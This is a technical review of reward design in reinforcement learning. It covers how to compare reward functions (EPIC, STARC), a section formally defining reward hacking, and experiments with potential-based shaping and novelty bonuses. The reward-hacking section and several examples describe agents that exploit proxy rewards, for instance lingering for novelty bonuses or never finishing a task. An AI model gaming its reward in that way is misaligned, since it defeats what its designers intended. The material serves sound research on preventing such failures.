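Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when a combination of three changes turns one into the other. The designer may multiply every reward by the same positive number, add a potential-based term, or move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. For example, if an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability and earns 10 in the first and 0 in the second, giving 5 in both rooms does not change any policy's expected return. Which changes of this last kind are allowed depends on the environment's probabilities, and a step that can never happen can have any reward.

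Any other change reorders at least one pair of policies, but it need not affect the best ones. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, described every change that keeps the same policies optimal. The designer picks a new value Ψ for each state, as high or low as they like, and then sets the rewards so that for every action

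average of [R′ + γΨ(next state)] ≤ Ψ(current state)

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under R. The optimal actions then achieve the new values, and every other action falls short by whatever amount the designer chose.

Suppose an agent chooses once between actions that earn 10, 9 and 0. A replacement reward that gives 10, 0 and 9 has the same optimal action, although it reverses the other two. A replacement that gives 10, 8 and 0 keeps the actions in order but still changes the ranking of policies, because policies can mix actions. A policy that takes the first action 85% of the time and the third 15% of the time earns 8.5 under both rewards, which is less than the second action's original reward of 9 but more than its replacement reward of 8. R′ therefore has to keep the gaps between actions in proportion to preserve the whole ranking, but it can preserve the optimal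 action just by keeping the others below it.

This is why many more rewards preserve the optimal policy than preserve the ranking. The three-room corridor has two moves in each room, so the designer sets six rewards. If the rewards must preserve the ranking, the designer can choose only four numbers, which are three potentials and a scale. If they only need to preserve the optimal policy, all six can vary within limits, so a small error in any of them doesn't harm a perfect learner.

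An example from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, shows how the extra freedom can lead to a bad outcome. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent's reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

Two rewards that rank policies the same way can still lead some learners to different final policies. Many algorithms add a bonus for randomness to the objective, so the final policy takes better actions more often instead of always taking the best one. With two actions worth 1 and 0, such a policy might take the better one 73% of the time. Doubling both rewards raises this to 88%, although the ranking of policies stays the same. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for these learners, adding potentials or shifting reward between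 outcomes leaves the final policy unchanged, but rescaling the reward can change it.

When actions have uncertain results, R′ can rank finished episodes correctly and still lead to a different choice of action than R. Suppose a chess reward R gives 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and R′ differs only in giving 0.9 for a draw. Both rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. But if a risky move wins 60% of the time and loses otherwise, its expected reward is 0.6, which is better than a certain draw under R and worse under R′. Skalse and colleagues therefore warn that error-free comparisons between episodes, which reveal only their order, may not contain enough information to find an optimal policy. Comparisons with a particular kind of random error contain more, since the frequency of the errors shows how close two episodes are in value.

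Two rewards that are equivalent in one environment may not be equivalent in another. If an action can never lead to a certain state during training, the reward for that transition has no effect and can take any value. If a small change to the environment makes the transition possible, that reward may determine what the agent does. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an action's transition probabilities in a given state differ between two environments, a reward equivalent to R in the first can give that action any average reward in that state in the second.

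### How far apart are two rewards?

Few replacements preserve R's ranking of policies exactly, so a designer also needs to know how bad an approximate match is. The difference between the two rewards is not a useful measure of this. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that R and 1000R can be very far apart but rank all policies alike, while εR and −εR, for a tiny positive ε, are close together but rank them in opposite orders.

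The usual way to test R′ as a replacement for R is to train an agent on R′ and score the agent by R. This takes a lot of computation, and when the score is low, the learning algorithm may be the cause. A high score is evidence only about the environment used in the test. Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no training, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It removes any differences between two rewards that can't affect the optimal policy in any environment, then measures the differences that remain.

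The first step removes potentials. EPIC replaces the reward for going from state s to s′ by action a with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state drawn at random and independently. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, subtracts the average reward for leaving s, and subtracts a constant. If the designer has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the average for leaving s contains −Φ(s) and the average for leaving s′ contains −Φ(s′), so both potentials cancel. Two rewards that differ only by a potential-based term come out identical.

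The second step removes scale. EPIC evaluates both adjusted rewards on a large sample of transitions, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution, and computes the correlation ρ between them. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 1 for opposite ones, and about 0.71 for unrelated ones.

In a grid of nine squares, the distance between a sparse reward and a different-looking dense one was 0, because the dense reward was a rescaled and shaped version of the sparse one. Two other rewards, Path and Cliff, had a distance of 0.27, even though they had the same optimal policy when every move succeeded. A training run in which the agent never slips would therefore not have revealed the difference between them. When the agent may slip, the optimal policy under Cliff takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid falling into squares with a penalty of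 4.

Gleave and colleagues also bounded the damage. If an agent follows an optimal policy for R′, its return under R falls short of the best possible by at most

16K × (size of R) × distance / (1 − γ)

where the size of R is its root-mean-square value over the sample, and K measures how badly the sample underrepresents the transitions that the two optimal policies make. K is 1 at best. The bound is loose. If all rewards have the same size r, no policy can fall short by more than 2r/(1 − γ), so the bound adds nothing unless the distance is below 1/(8K). With a sample spread evenly over all conceivable transitions, K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

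In practice, the distances were more informative than the bound. Gleave and colleagues trained reward models for a task in which a point must get around a wall to reach a goal, then trained new agents on each model. Returns under the true reward are negative in this task, and agents trained on that reward scored −5.19.

| Training reward | EPIC distance, random sample | EPIC distance, mixed sample | Return under the true reward |
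|---|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to reward values | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Model fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Model fitted to demonstrations (states only) | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Model fitted to demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

The low distances also predicted good returns in a second maze with the wall in a different place. The experimenters designed Mirage, the reward in the last row, to get a misleadingly low distance. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives more than the goal does. An agent moving at random seldom reaches that spot, so a sample of its moves gave Mirage the lowest distance in the table, yet agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as any. Adding moves by an expert, who gets round the wall, made the difference show up in the distance.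 A low distance can therefore be misleading when the sample of transitions leaves out places that a strong learner may reach.

EPIC pairs states at random, so it evaluates a reward model on jumps between distant states that no agent could make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Dynamics-Aware Comparison, 2022) objects that a learned reward is unreliable so far from its training data. Its measure, DARD, uses knowledge of how the environment moves from state to state. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related case in which the available data cover few of the possible transitions.

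In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) went further and required the distance to be 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in the given environment. EPIC does not meet this requirement because it does not remove shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes. One version of STARC fixes a reference policy, such as acting at random, and replaces the reward for each action with that action's advantage. The advantage is how much more reward the agent expects from taking the action once and then following the reference policy than from following the reference policy throughout. Neither adding potentials nor shifting reward between outcomes changes the advantages. The method then divides the advantages by their overall size to remove differences in scale, and measures an ordinary distance between the results.

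STARC distances give both upper and lower bounds on the loss from replacing R with R′. If R′ rates one policy at least as high as another, the loss under R from switching to it, as a fraction of the range of returns R allows, is at most a constant times the distance. For some such pair of policies, the loss is also at least another constant times the distance. EPIC cannot have such a lower bound because it has to work for all environments at once. In an environment that sends the agent to a random state whatever it does, all policies earn the same return, so even opposite rewards cause no loss.

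To compare the measures, Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the version of STARC that used the same kind of distance. In a simulated robot arm, where they had to estimate the distances from samples, the estimated distance between the task reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, so a designer could use them to choose among several replacements but not to confirm that a particular replacement is close to the task reward.

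All these measures require R, or something close to it, for comparison. When nobody can write R down, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models with each other instead. They reason that a large group of similar models is more likely to be right.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

A distance gives the size of a possible loss. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when there can be no loss at all. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π. A proxy R′ is hackable with respect to R if there are two policies, π₁ and π₂, such that

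J(π₂) > J(π₁) under R′, but J(π₂) < J(π₁) under R

In other words, the agent can change its policy in a way that raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such change is possible, improving the proxy return never lowers the true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, since it scores a clean attic (worth 1 to the owner) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (worth 2). A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom seems to be safe even though it ignores the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe, depending on the numbers. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy can safely count them equally. If the kitchen is worth 3, this is unsafe,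 because the proxy scores the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

The safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. Take the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom, and compare two policies:

- Always clean the attic and nothing else. The proxy gives 1 and the owner gets 1.
- Always clean the kitchen, and clean the attic 90% of the time. The proxy gives 0.9 and the owner gets 1.9.

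Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy by 0.1 but lowers the return under R by 0.9. Skalse and colleagues proved that over all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose actions at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that give every policy the same return and those that rank all policies exactly as R does.

The reason is that expected return is a sum of the rewards for each state-action pair, weighted by how often the policy visits that pair, with later visits discounted. We can picture a policy as a point whose coordinates are these discounted visit counts, and a reward as an arrow along which returns rise. If two arrows point in different directions, some small step raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. (Potentials don't matter here, since they add the same amount to every policy's return.) If a policy takes every action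 with some probability, a small enough step in any direction leads to another policy, so a policy with these changed returns always exists.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) summarises the result as equivalence "up to scaling", which leaves out the potentials. It also calls the definition too restrictive, and this criticism is correct because hardly any proxy that a designer would want to use preserves the full ranking.

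Restricting the policies helps only if the restriction leaves no room for small steps. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, doesn't help because both sets still allow such steps. But if the set of policies is finite and at least two of them differ in their visit counts, there is always a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable and doesn't rank them exactly as R does. Such a proxy can be found by turning the arrow for R gradually towards a reward that reverses some pair of policies, and stopping just before the first reversal. At that point the two policies about to be reversed are tied, which doesn't count as a reversal. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, which is why the robot's two-room proxy looked safe at first.

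*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes the restriction about as far as possible, to just two policies, and proves that the repaired reward isn't hackable on that pair. One is the optimal policy for the repaired reward, and the other is a reference policy. The repaired reward therefore can't rank its own optimal policy above the reference policy while the true reward ranks them the other way around. The proof doesn't cover other policies that the agent might pass through while learning.

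A hackable proxy may never be hacked. The definition counts reversals that lower the true reward by only a millionth of a point, as well as reversals that no learner would ever come across. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that could solve climate change but scores badly at washing dishes. Such a policy makes the dishwashing reward hackable, but nobody expects the agent to find it while learning to wash dishes. They suggest measuring how likely a learner is to come across a harmful reversal, or ignoring reversals below some size. *Correlated Proxies* calls for a definition that separates reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the task and sets a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred.

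The theorem also counts as hackable many replacements that a perfect learner could use without harm. For example, if three actions are worth 10, 9 and 0 and the replacement reward gives them 10, 0 and 9, an agent that finds the optimal policy for the replacement still takes the action the designer wants. Whether a replacement works depends on the learner as well as on the two rewards, and some researchers have based reward design on that dependence.

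### Should the reward state the goal?

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as "learning what to do so as to maximise a numerical reward signal" (quoted in *The Reward Problem*, 2024). Sutton and Barto advise designers to use that signal to tell the agent what to achieve, not how. A chess agent, for example, should earn reward for winning, but not for taking pieces or controlling the centre. Designers should put any knowledge of how to win into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates.

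The reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of a reward can capture everything we mean by goals. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) examines this idea by separating the task a designer has in mind from the reward the agent receives. The reward can't always match the task. In their paper on reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues looked at an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Only 12 of the 24 ways to order these policies correspond to any reward on states and actions.

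Barto himself helped to develop a different view in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009). Evolution selects for reproductive success, but animals also feel rewarded by food, warmth and novelty, which have tended to lead to reproduction. Similarly, a designer can judge an agent by R but let it learn from a different reward, R′. In the optimal reward problem, the designer searches a set of candidate rewards for the R′ that gives the highest expected return under R when the agent learns from it.

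If R is one of the candidates, the best R′ can't do worse than R. If the agent always finds an optimal policy for whatever reward it receives, no R′ can do better than R. Any advantage must therefore come from the agent's limits, such as a short life, poor exploration, or an inability to plan far ahead.

The Hungry-Thirsty experiment shows such an advantage. An agent lives in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieves its hunger for one step, but it can't eat while thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The designer's measure of success counts the steps on which the agent isn't hungry, whether or not it is thirsty. Singh and colleagues gave learning agents many different rewards, each a set of four numbers for the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let every agent learn for a limited lifetime. Unlike the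 designer's measure, the best reward made being hungry and thirsty worse than being hungry alone, so an agent had a reason to drink before it had learned that drinking makes eating possible.

The effect of the agent's limits is easy to calculate in a simplified version. Food and water are five moves apart, the agent starts thirsty at the food, and the learner is replaced with a planner that finds the best plan for its next few steps. The agent earns 1 for every step without hunger. It has to walk to the water, drink, walk back and eat, so its first reward comes with the twelfth action, beyond the range of a planner that looks only six steps ahead. If the agent also earns w for every step without thirst, the first reward falls within that range, because drinking is the sixth action.

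At the water, the six-step planner chooses between staying to drink and going to eat. Ignoring discounting, staying is worth 6w. If it leaves, it reaches the food without thirst with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and collects some of the thirst reward on the way. With w = 0.1, going is worth about 1.07 and staying 0.6, so it goes. With w = 0.8, going is worth about 4.4 and staying 4.8, so it stays at the water and never eats again.

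| Reward for a step without thirst (w) | Steps without hunger, planning six steps ahead | Steps without hunger, planning very far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no plan earns anything, so it wanders | 39% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 39% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 39% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% |

The far-sighted planner reaches 39% without help, and no value of w improves on that. The short-sighted planner does equally well with w = 0.1 but fails without this help. At w = 0.8, the same reward is harmless for one planner and ruinous for the other, so whether a reward is good depends on the agent that uses it.

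In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis made the general claim that well-designed rewards can compensate for an agent's limits. To find such rewards, the Hungry-Thirsty search had to run agents through whole lifetimes, whereas *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* improves the reward while a single agent is acting. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call the earlier results weak mitigation, meaning that a better reward exists for an agent with limited computing power. A designer also has to ask whether the computation used to find that reward would have helped more if the agent had used it to plan.

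Sutton and Barto's advice suggests a strong reply to the Hungry-Thirsty result. The useful knowledge was that an agent is in a better position when it isn't thirsty, which is a fact about value. The designer could have given this knowledge to the six-step planner as an estimate of the value of the state where its plan ends. As the planner looks further ahead, discounting reduces the effect of that estimate and of any errors in it. A reward for not being thirsty, however, stays in the objective permanently, and at w = 2 it keeps even the far-sighted planner away from the food. A reward that suits today's agent may therefore have to change whenever the agent improves, and people who tune rewards by trial and error tend to fit them to one algorithm.

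Singh and colleagues can answer that every agent in use has limits, and that the advice to reward only the goal is guaranteed to be right only for an agent without limits. Good estimates of value are hard to get, whereas a single number between 0 and about 0.5 was enough to get the short-sighted planner to the food. The designer hasn't given up the goal either, because the search still selects the reward according to R. But this defence assumes that the designer can measure R easily and often, as when R is a count of the steps without hunger. If R is a person's considered judgement of a long answer, testing each candidate reward requires a trained agent and many such judgements. If the designer uses a proxy for R instead, the search may choose the reward that does best on the proxy rather than on R.

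## Experiments that add a bonus to the reward

To find out how a bonus affects learning, experimenters keep the task and learning algorithm fixed, vary only the bonus F, and judge every agent by the task reward R.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a single hint, the distance to the goal, and preregistered their conditions and statistical tests. Their agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through the only gap in a line of wall or lava. They trained it with PPO 160 times, with ten runs per condition. Some agents received only the reward for reaching the goal. Others also received a potential-based bonus, calculated from either the straight-line distance or the length of the shortest open path. A last group received a plain bonus for each step closer to the goal, with no penalty for stepping back.

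None of the 20 runs with the plain bonus learned the task. On the lava grid, agents learned faster with the shortest-path potential than with the goal reward alone or the straight-line potential, although the weakest of these comparisons was barely significant (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential brought no detectable gain. It more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training, which fits the prediction that an inexperienced agent would be drawn to the lava's potential of 0.

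Both potentials have the same guarantee, so the difference comes from how well they describe the route. Even with the better one, the shortest-path potential, some runs on the wall grid got stuck in loops and never learned when the agent could see only five by five squares. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small reward a negative potential gives for standing still. But raising the potential to remove that reward didn't stop the loops, so the reward can't be the whole explanation.

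### Turning advice into a potential

Designers often find it easier to say which moves look good than to assign a number to every state. "Go right or down" is useful advice in a grid whose goal is at the bottom right, but a reward of 1 for each such move is not a difference of potentials. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such advice into that form automatically.

In their method, the agent learns a second table, Φ, alongside its Q-values. Φ predicts the discounted total of advice rewards still to come, with the sign reversed. The shaping term is then

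F = γΦ(next state, next action) − Φ(current state, current action)

with each Φ taken at the time the agent arrives. Suppose the advice gives 1 for every step right, γ is 0.9, and the agent will keep going right forever. Φ settles at −10, and F = 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. Once Φ has settled, in other words, the agent receives exactly the advice reward.

The agent ends up learning from R plus the raw advice, which can change the optimal policy. Harutyunyan and colleagues had argued in 2015 that the method preserved the optimal policy as long as Φ started at 0. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-wrote, identified the mistake in their proof. From any time step on, the shaping terms add up to minus the current Φ for the action the agent takes. The 2015 proof used the initial Φ instead, which is correct only for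 the first action. Since Φ differs between actions, subtracting it can change which action has the highest Q-value.

To demonstrate this, they used a grid of only four squares with a reward of 1 for entering the goal and γ = 0.3. A deliberately bad adviser gave 1 for every step away from the goal. An agent next to the goal can enter it for 1, or it can step away and back forever, for which the raw advice gives

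1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + … ≈ 1.10

The agent therefore does better by never finishing. Over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy, and starting them with more random exploration didn't help.

A simple correction for the error is to add the current Φ back whenever the agent compares actions. Corrected agents found the optimal policy despite the bad adviser, but with a good adviser they learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Good advice makes Φ more and more negative for the recommended actions. Adding back the latest value therefore subtracts more than the earlier shaping rewards contributed, so the agent turns away from those actions.

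Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its Q-values from R only and keeps the advice in the separate table Φ. It then picks the action with the highest

Q − ξΦ

where subtracting Φ favours the actions the adviser likes. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. After that the agent is an ordinary learner with the original reward, so the advice can't affect what it finally converges to.

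In the four-square grid, PIES found the optimal policy with the bad adviser and learned slightly faster than an unaided agent with the good one. The gain over the unaided agent was clearer in two larger tasks, where the corrected 2015 method did not speed up learning. The first was a 20-by-20 grid (50 runs), in which the adviser gave 1 for moving right or down. The second was cart-pole (30 runs), in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and the adviser rewarded pushes towards the side the pole was leaning to.

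These results make PIES look a little better than it is. Behboudian and colleagues tried several values of C and kept the best one for each kind of advice. In the four-square grid, the best value was 5 for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one, so the bad advice was gone after about five episodes. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't tune C this way. The researchers also tested bad advice only in the four-square grid, where an agent can recover from it quickly.

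### Bonuses for novelty

An intrinsic bonus, which needs no adviser, rewards the agent for reaching states that it has rarely visited or predicts poorly. This exploration is meant to help the agent find the task reward. A simple version gives α/n for the nth visit to a state, where α sets the size of the bonus. Random network distillation (RND) does something similar for images, training one network to predict the output of a second, whose random weights stay fixed. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar images and shrinks as the first network trains on them.

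Such bonuses are usually not potential-based. They depend on the agent's history as well as on the states before and after a step. They also reward the agent for reaching a state without subtracting anything when it leaves, so the agent gains reward by going around a loop, although the gain shrinks each time. In the best-known failure, the "noisy TV" problem, an agent finds a screen that shows random images and keeps watching because it can never learn to predict the next image.

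A visit-count bonus can distract an agent in a less obvious way, by making it delay reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is worth 1, γ is 0.995, α is 0.025, and the agent stands one step from the goal on a square it has visited once. Waiting one step reduces the goal's discounted value by about 0.005, but it also counts as a second visit, which adds a bonus of 0.0125. A third visit adds 0.0083 and a fourth adds 0.0063, so the agent does best to wait three steps before finishing. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.005, waiting reduces the goal's discounted value by 0.01 and a second visit adds only 0.0025, so the agent should go straight to the goal.

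*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) gives a general account of when such bonuses help. It treats what the agent has learned so far as part of the state, so an action can be valuable both for the information it brings and for the environment state it leads to. An ordinary learner may misjudge either value, and a bonus can compensate for the error. A bonus that is a difference of potentials over this larger state does not change the best learning strategy, but other bonuses can mislead even an ideal learner.

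The first method in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), called PBIM, gives the agent its novelty bonuses as usual and subtracts them all, adjusted for discounting, on the last step of the episode. If the agent receives a bonus of 0.5 on the first step and the episode ends five steps later, with γ = 0.9, PBIM subtracts 0.5/0.9⁵ ≈ 0.85, which is worth 0.5 when discounted back to the first step. At any point in the episode, the amount to be subtracted for past bonuses is already fixed, and any new bonus will be cancelled later, so no action can change the discounted total of the bonuses and the final subtraction. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's future actions. Visit counts and RND meet this condition, but some other bonuses do not.

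Bonuses that always cancel can still help because the agent takes a long time to learn about the deduction that cancels them at the end of the episode. Forbes and colleagues deliberately lengthen the reward horizon so that the agent explores for the sake of the bonuses before it learns that they are worthless. However, if the deduction is large, the agent can learn to treat the last part of an episode, where the goal is, as a bad place to be. A normalised version therefore first subtracts the average bonus from each step, so that the final deduction is about zero on average.

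Their second method, generalized reward matching (GRM), lets the designer choose when to take each bonus back. With a delay of D steps, the agent receives

F(t) − F(t − D)/γᴰ

and any charges still outstanding fall due on the last step. A delay of 0 cancels every bonus at once, and a delay as long as the episode gives PBIM.

Forbes and colleagues tested both methods in DoorKey, a grid in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They trained a PPO agent with memory for 10 million steps. The two settings below are the same as in the waiting example, so the novelty bonus makes waiting worthwhile only in the second.

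| Added reward | Steps to converge, α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | Final episode length | Steps to converge, α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Final episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million | 35.9 | never | 634.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 2.29 million | 37.1 | never | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, 10-step delay | 1.01 million | 37.4 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
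| GRM, 10-step delay, normalised | 1.85 million | 36.8 | 1.19 million | 38.0 |

In the first setting, the novelty bonus halved the training time, and the agent reached the goal about as directly as any other agent. In the second, the agent solved the task only with the bonus, but it took 62 steps when about 37 would have been enough. Subtracting each bonus ten steps after it was given removed the extra steps and also sped up learning. PBIM without normalisation failed completely, although it has the same guarantee.

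The paper gives one result for each setting and reports no repeat runs. The spread it shows is across 16 parallel copies of the environment, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The gap between 62 and 37 steps is harder to attribute to chance, because it also appeared at a third setting, α = 0.02.

A second experiment tested whether the corrections protect an agent from a bonus it doesn't need. In cliff walking, the agent crosses a small grid along the edge of a cliff, and the shortest safe route takes 13 steps. Forbes and colleagues trained table-based Q-learning agents on it, ten per condition, with RND as the bonus. Agents without a bonus learned the best route in about 500 episodes, while those with plain RND needed about 4,000 to earn similar rewards. In the final test, only the agents without a bonus and those with a one-step delay took the shortest route every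 time.

They then widened the grid to 50 columns, expecting the agent to need a bonus to find the goal. But the agents without one were still among the best, and most of the others finished within about a step of them, so this version gives little evidence that the bonuses helped.

### Montezuma's Revenge

An agent can solve the small grids even when an added reward helps little. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, it has to climb ladders, avoid enemies and collect keys before it scores anything, and agents without a novelty bonus rarely score at all. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested PBIM, GRM and PIES on this game, applying each to the novelty bonus RND. None scored higher than plain RND, which isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

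PBIM never scored a point in its two runs, one with normalisation and one without. An episode can last 4,500 steps, and with γ = 0.99 a bonus from the first step then leads to a final penalty more than 10¹⁹ times as large. After penalties of that size, the agents only stood still. GRM did best with a one-step delay, where the penalties can't grow. It still scored significantly less than plain RND, both with normalisation (p = 0.009) and without (p = 0.031), in ten runs of each version compared with 20 runs of RND.

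PIES failed for a different reason. The experimenters set the bonus to fade to zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the halfway point approached and never recovered. PIES preserves the optimal policy because the agent ends up learning from the original reward alone, but in this game agents needed the bonus for more than half of training.

The action-dependent method, ADOPS, removes only the part of a bonus that would change the agent's choice. It uses two critics, one that predicts the task reward and one that predicts future bonuses. Suppose the agent's current policy is worth 5.0 in task reward, and an action would lower that to 4.8 but bring 0.5 more in bonuses. Without a correction, the action would look better, so ADOPS cuts the extra 0.5 to just under 0.2, which leaves the action looking slightly worse. If the action brought only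 0.1 more in bonuses, ADOPS would leave them unchanged. It also raises the bonus for an action that is at least as good for the task but would look worse because it brings less novelty.

Total bonuses can therefore differ between actions, which no potential-based method allows. This doesn't contradict the 1999 converse, because that result concerns a designer who knows nothing about the environment, while ADOPS uses its critics' estimates of each action's value in that environment. The proof of its guarantee assumes that these estimates are accurate and that training settles only on policies that no small change would improve. A critic trained on almost no task reward can't be accurate, so a variant called ADOPES starts the agent with plain RND and phases in the correction.

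All three versions of the method scored higher on average than plain RND over 20 runs each, and all three significantly outscored PIES. The paper reports a significant advantage over RND only for ADOPES (p = 0.038), which is modest evidence because it was one of several comparisons. Halving the bonus made ADOPES learn faster, and Forbes and colleagues think PIES also did well early on because its bonus passed through better values as it faded to zero. Some of the correction's apparent effect may therefore come from the size of the bonus.

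### A constant that shouldn't matter

Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state can determine whether an agent learns anything in the time available, even though it can't change the optimal policy.

Their explanation starts from the learner's first update. If every estimate starts at the same value, Q₀, the estimate for an action rises when

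reward + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

and falls when it is smaller. A good hint should put steps towards the goal above this threshold and other steps below it. If all the rewards lie above the threshold, whatever the agent happens to try first looks good, and it repeats that. If they all lie below, each action looks worse once the agent has tried it, and it has to work through all the others. Adding −b/(1 − γ) to every potential raises the reward for each ordinary step by b, so the designer can choose b to put the threshold in the right place.

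Müller and Kudenko tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1 with several values of b in a grid with a nearly perfect potential, averaging over five runs. When only the goal gave a reward, the agent learned the route within 250,000 steps only if b matched the starting value. When every step gave a reward of −1 instead, the agent learned quickly in some runs with the matching b and not at all in others. The large shift had made the potentials very negative, and episodes that ran out of time ended in a state with potential 0, so timing out brought a large reward. Some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out.

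They then used DQN, a version of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the Q-values, with ten runs per setting. In cart-pole, where each step with the pole upright gives a reward of 1, a potential based on the pole's angle helped if b was zero or negative. With every positive b they tried, the pole fell almost immediately. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and each step gives a reward of -1, the potential was the car's speed. Setting b = 1 gave the best results, and the agent solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1.

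Setting b = 1 affects the two tasks so differently because their episodes end for different reasons. With γ = 0.99, this shift lowers every potential by 100, so the step that ends an episode gains an extra 100. This rewards success in Mountain Car, where an episode ends early only when the car reaches the top, but failure in cart-pole, where it ends early when the pole falls. Balancing the pole still earns a higher discounted total, but the agent receives the reward for dropping it long before it has learned the value of balancing.

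### Do potentials survive in PPO?

Many current algorithms learn from the rewards of many steps at once, so the potentials between the first and last steps cancel. In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) gave this as a reason to avoid PPO and similar methods. They expected the shaping terms in those methods to cancel without affecting learning, but didn't test this.

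The cancellation is real but usually incomplete. PPO normally weights later steps by a further factor, λ. If the critic hasn't yet learned anything about the potentials, the shaping terms in its learning signal add up to

−Φ(now) + γ(1 − λ) × [Φ(1 step later) + γλΦ(2 steps later) + …]

With λ = 1, every later potential cancels, except any left where the sum is cut off. With λ = 0.95, the value Khabibullaev and Dandekar used, a twentieth of each remains, reduced further the later it comes. Their shortest-path potential sped up PPO, so the cancellation doesn't always remove the benefit.

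Even a perfect potential can fail to help. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tested shaping in a trading game between a broker and a trader, using the game's known optimal values as the potentials. The experimenters trained five pairs of brokers with PPO, giving both members of a pair the same initial weights and market data. Shaping raised the mean payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and helped in only three of the five pairs. It also made the rewards about 75% more variable from step to step. Five pairs are too few to rule out a useful gain, but any gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

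Designers seldom have perfect potentials and often estimate them from data. Juliani and colleagues did this with recordings of simulated robots whose sensors gave more information than the new agent would have. They trained agents with soft actor-critic, which learns from single steps, in 18 settings with five runs each. Two standard ways of estimating the potential averaged 0.85 and 0.96 times the score of an agent without shaping, so both did harm overall. Their own method, which estimates an upper limit on each state's value to allow for the missing information, averaged 1.29. Much of that gain came from one setting, where the score nearly quadrupled but varied widely between runs, and the median was 1.09.

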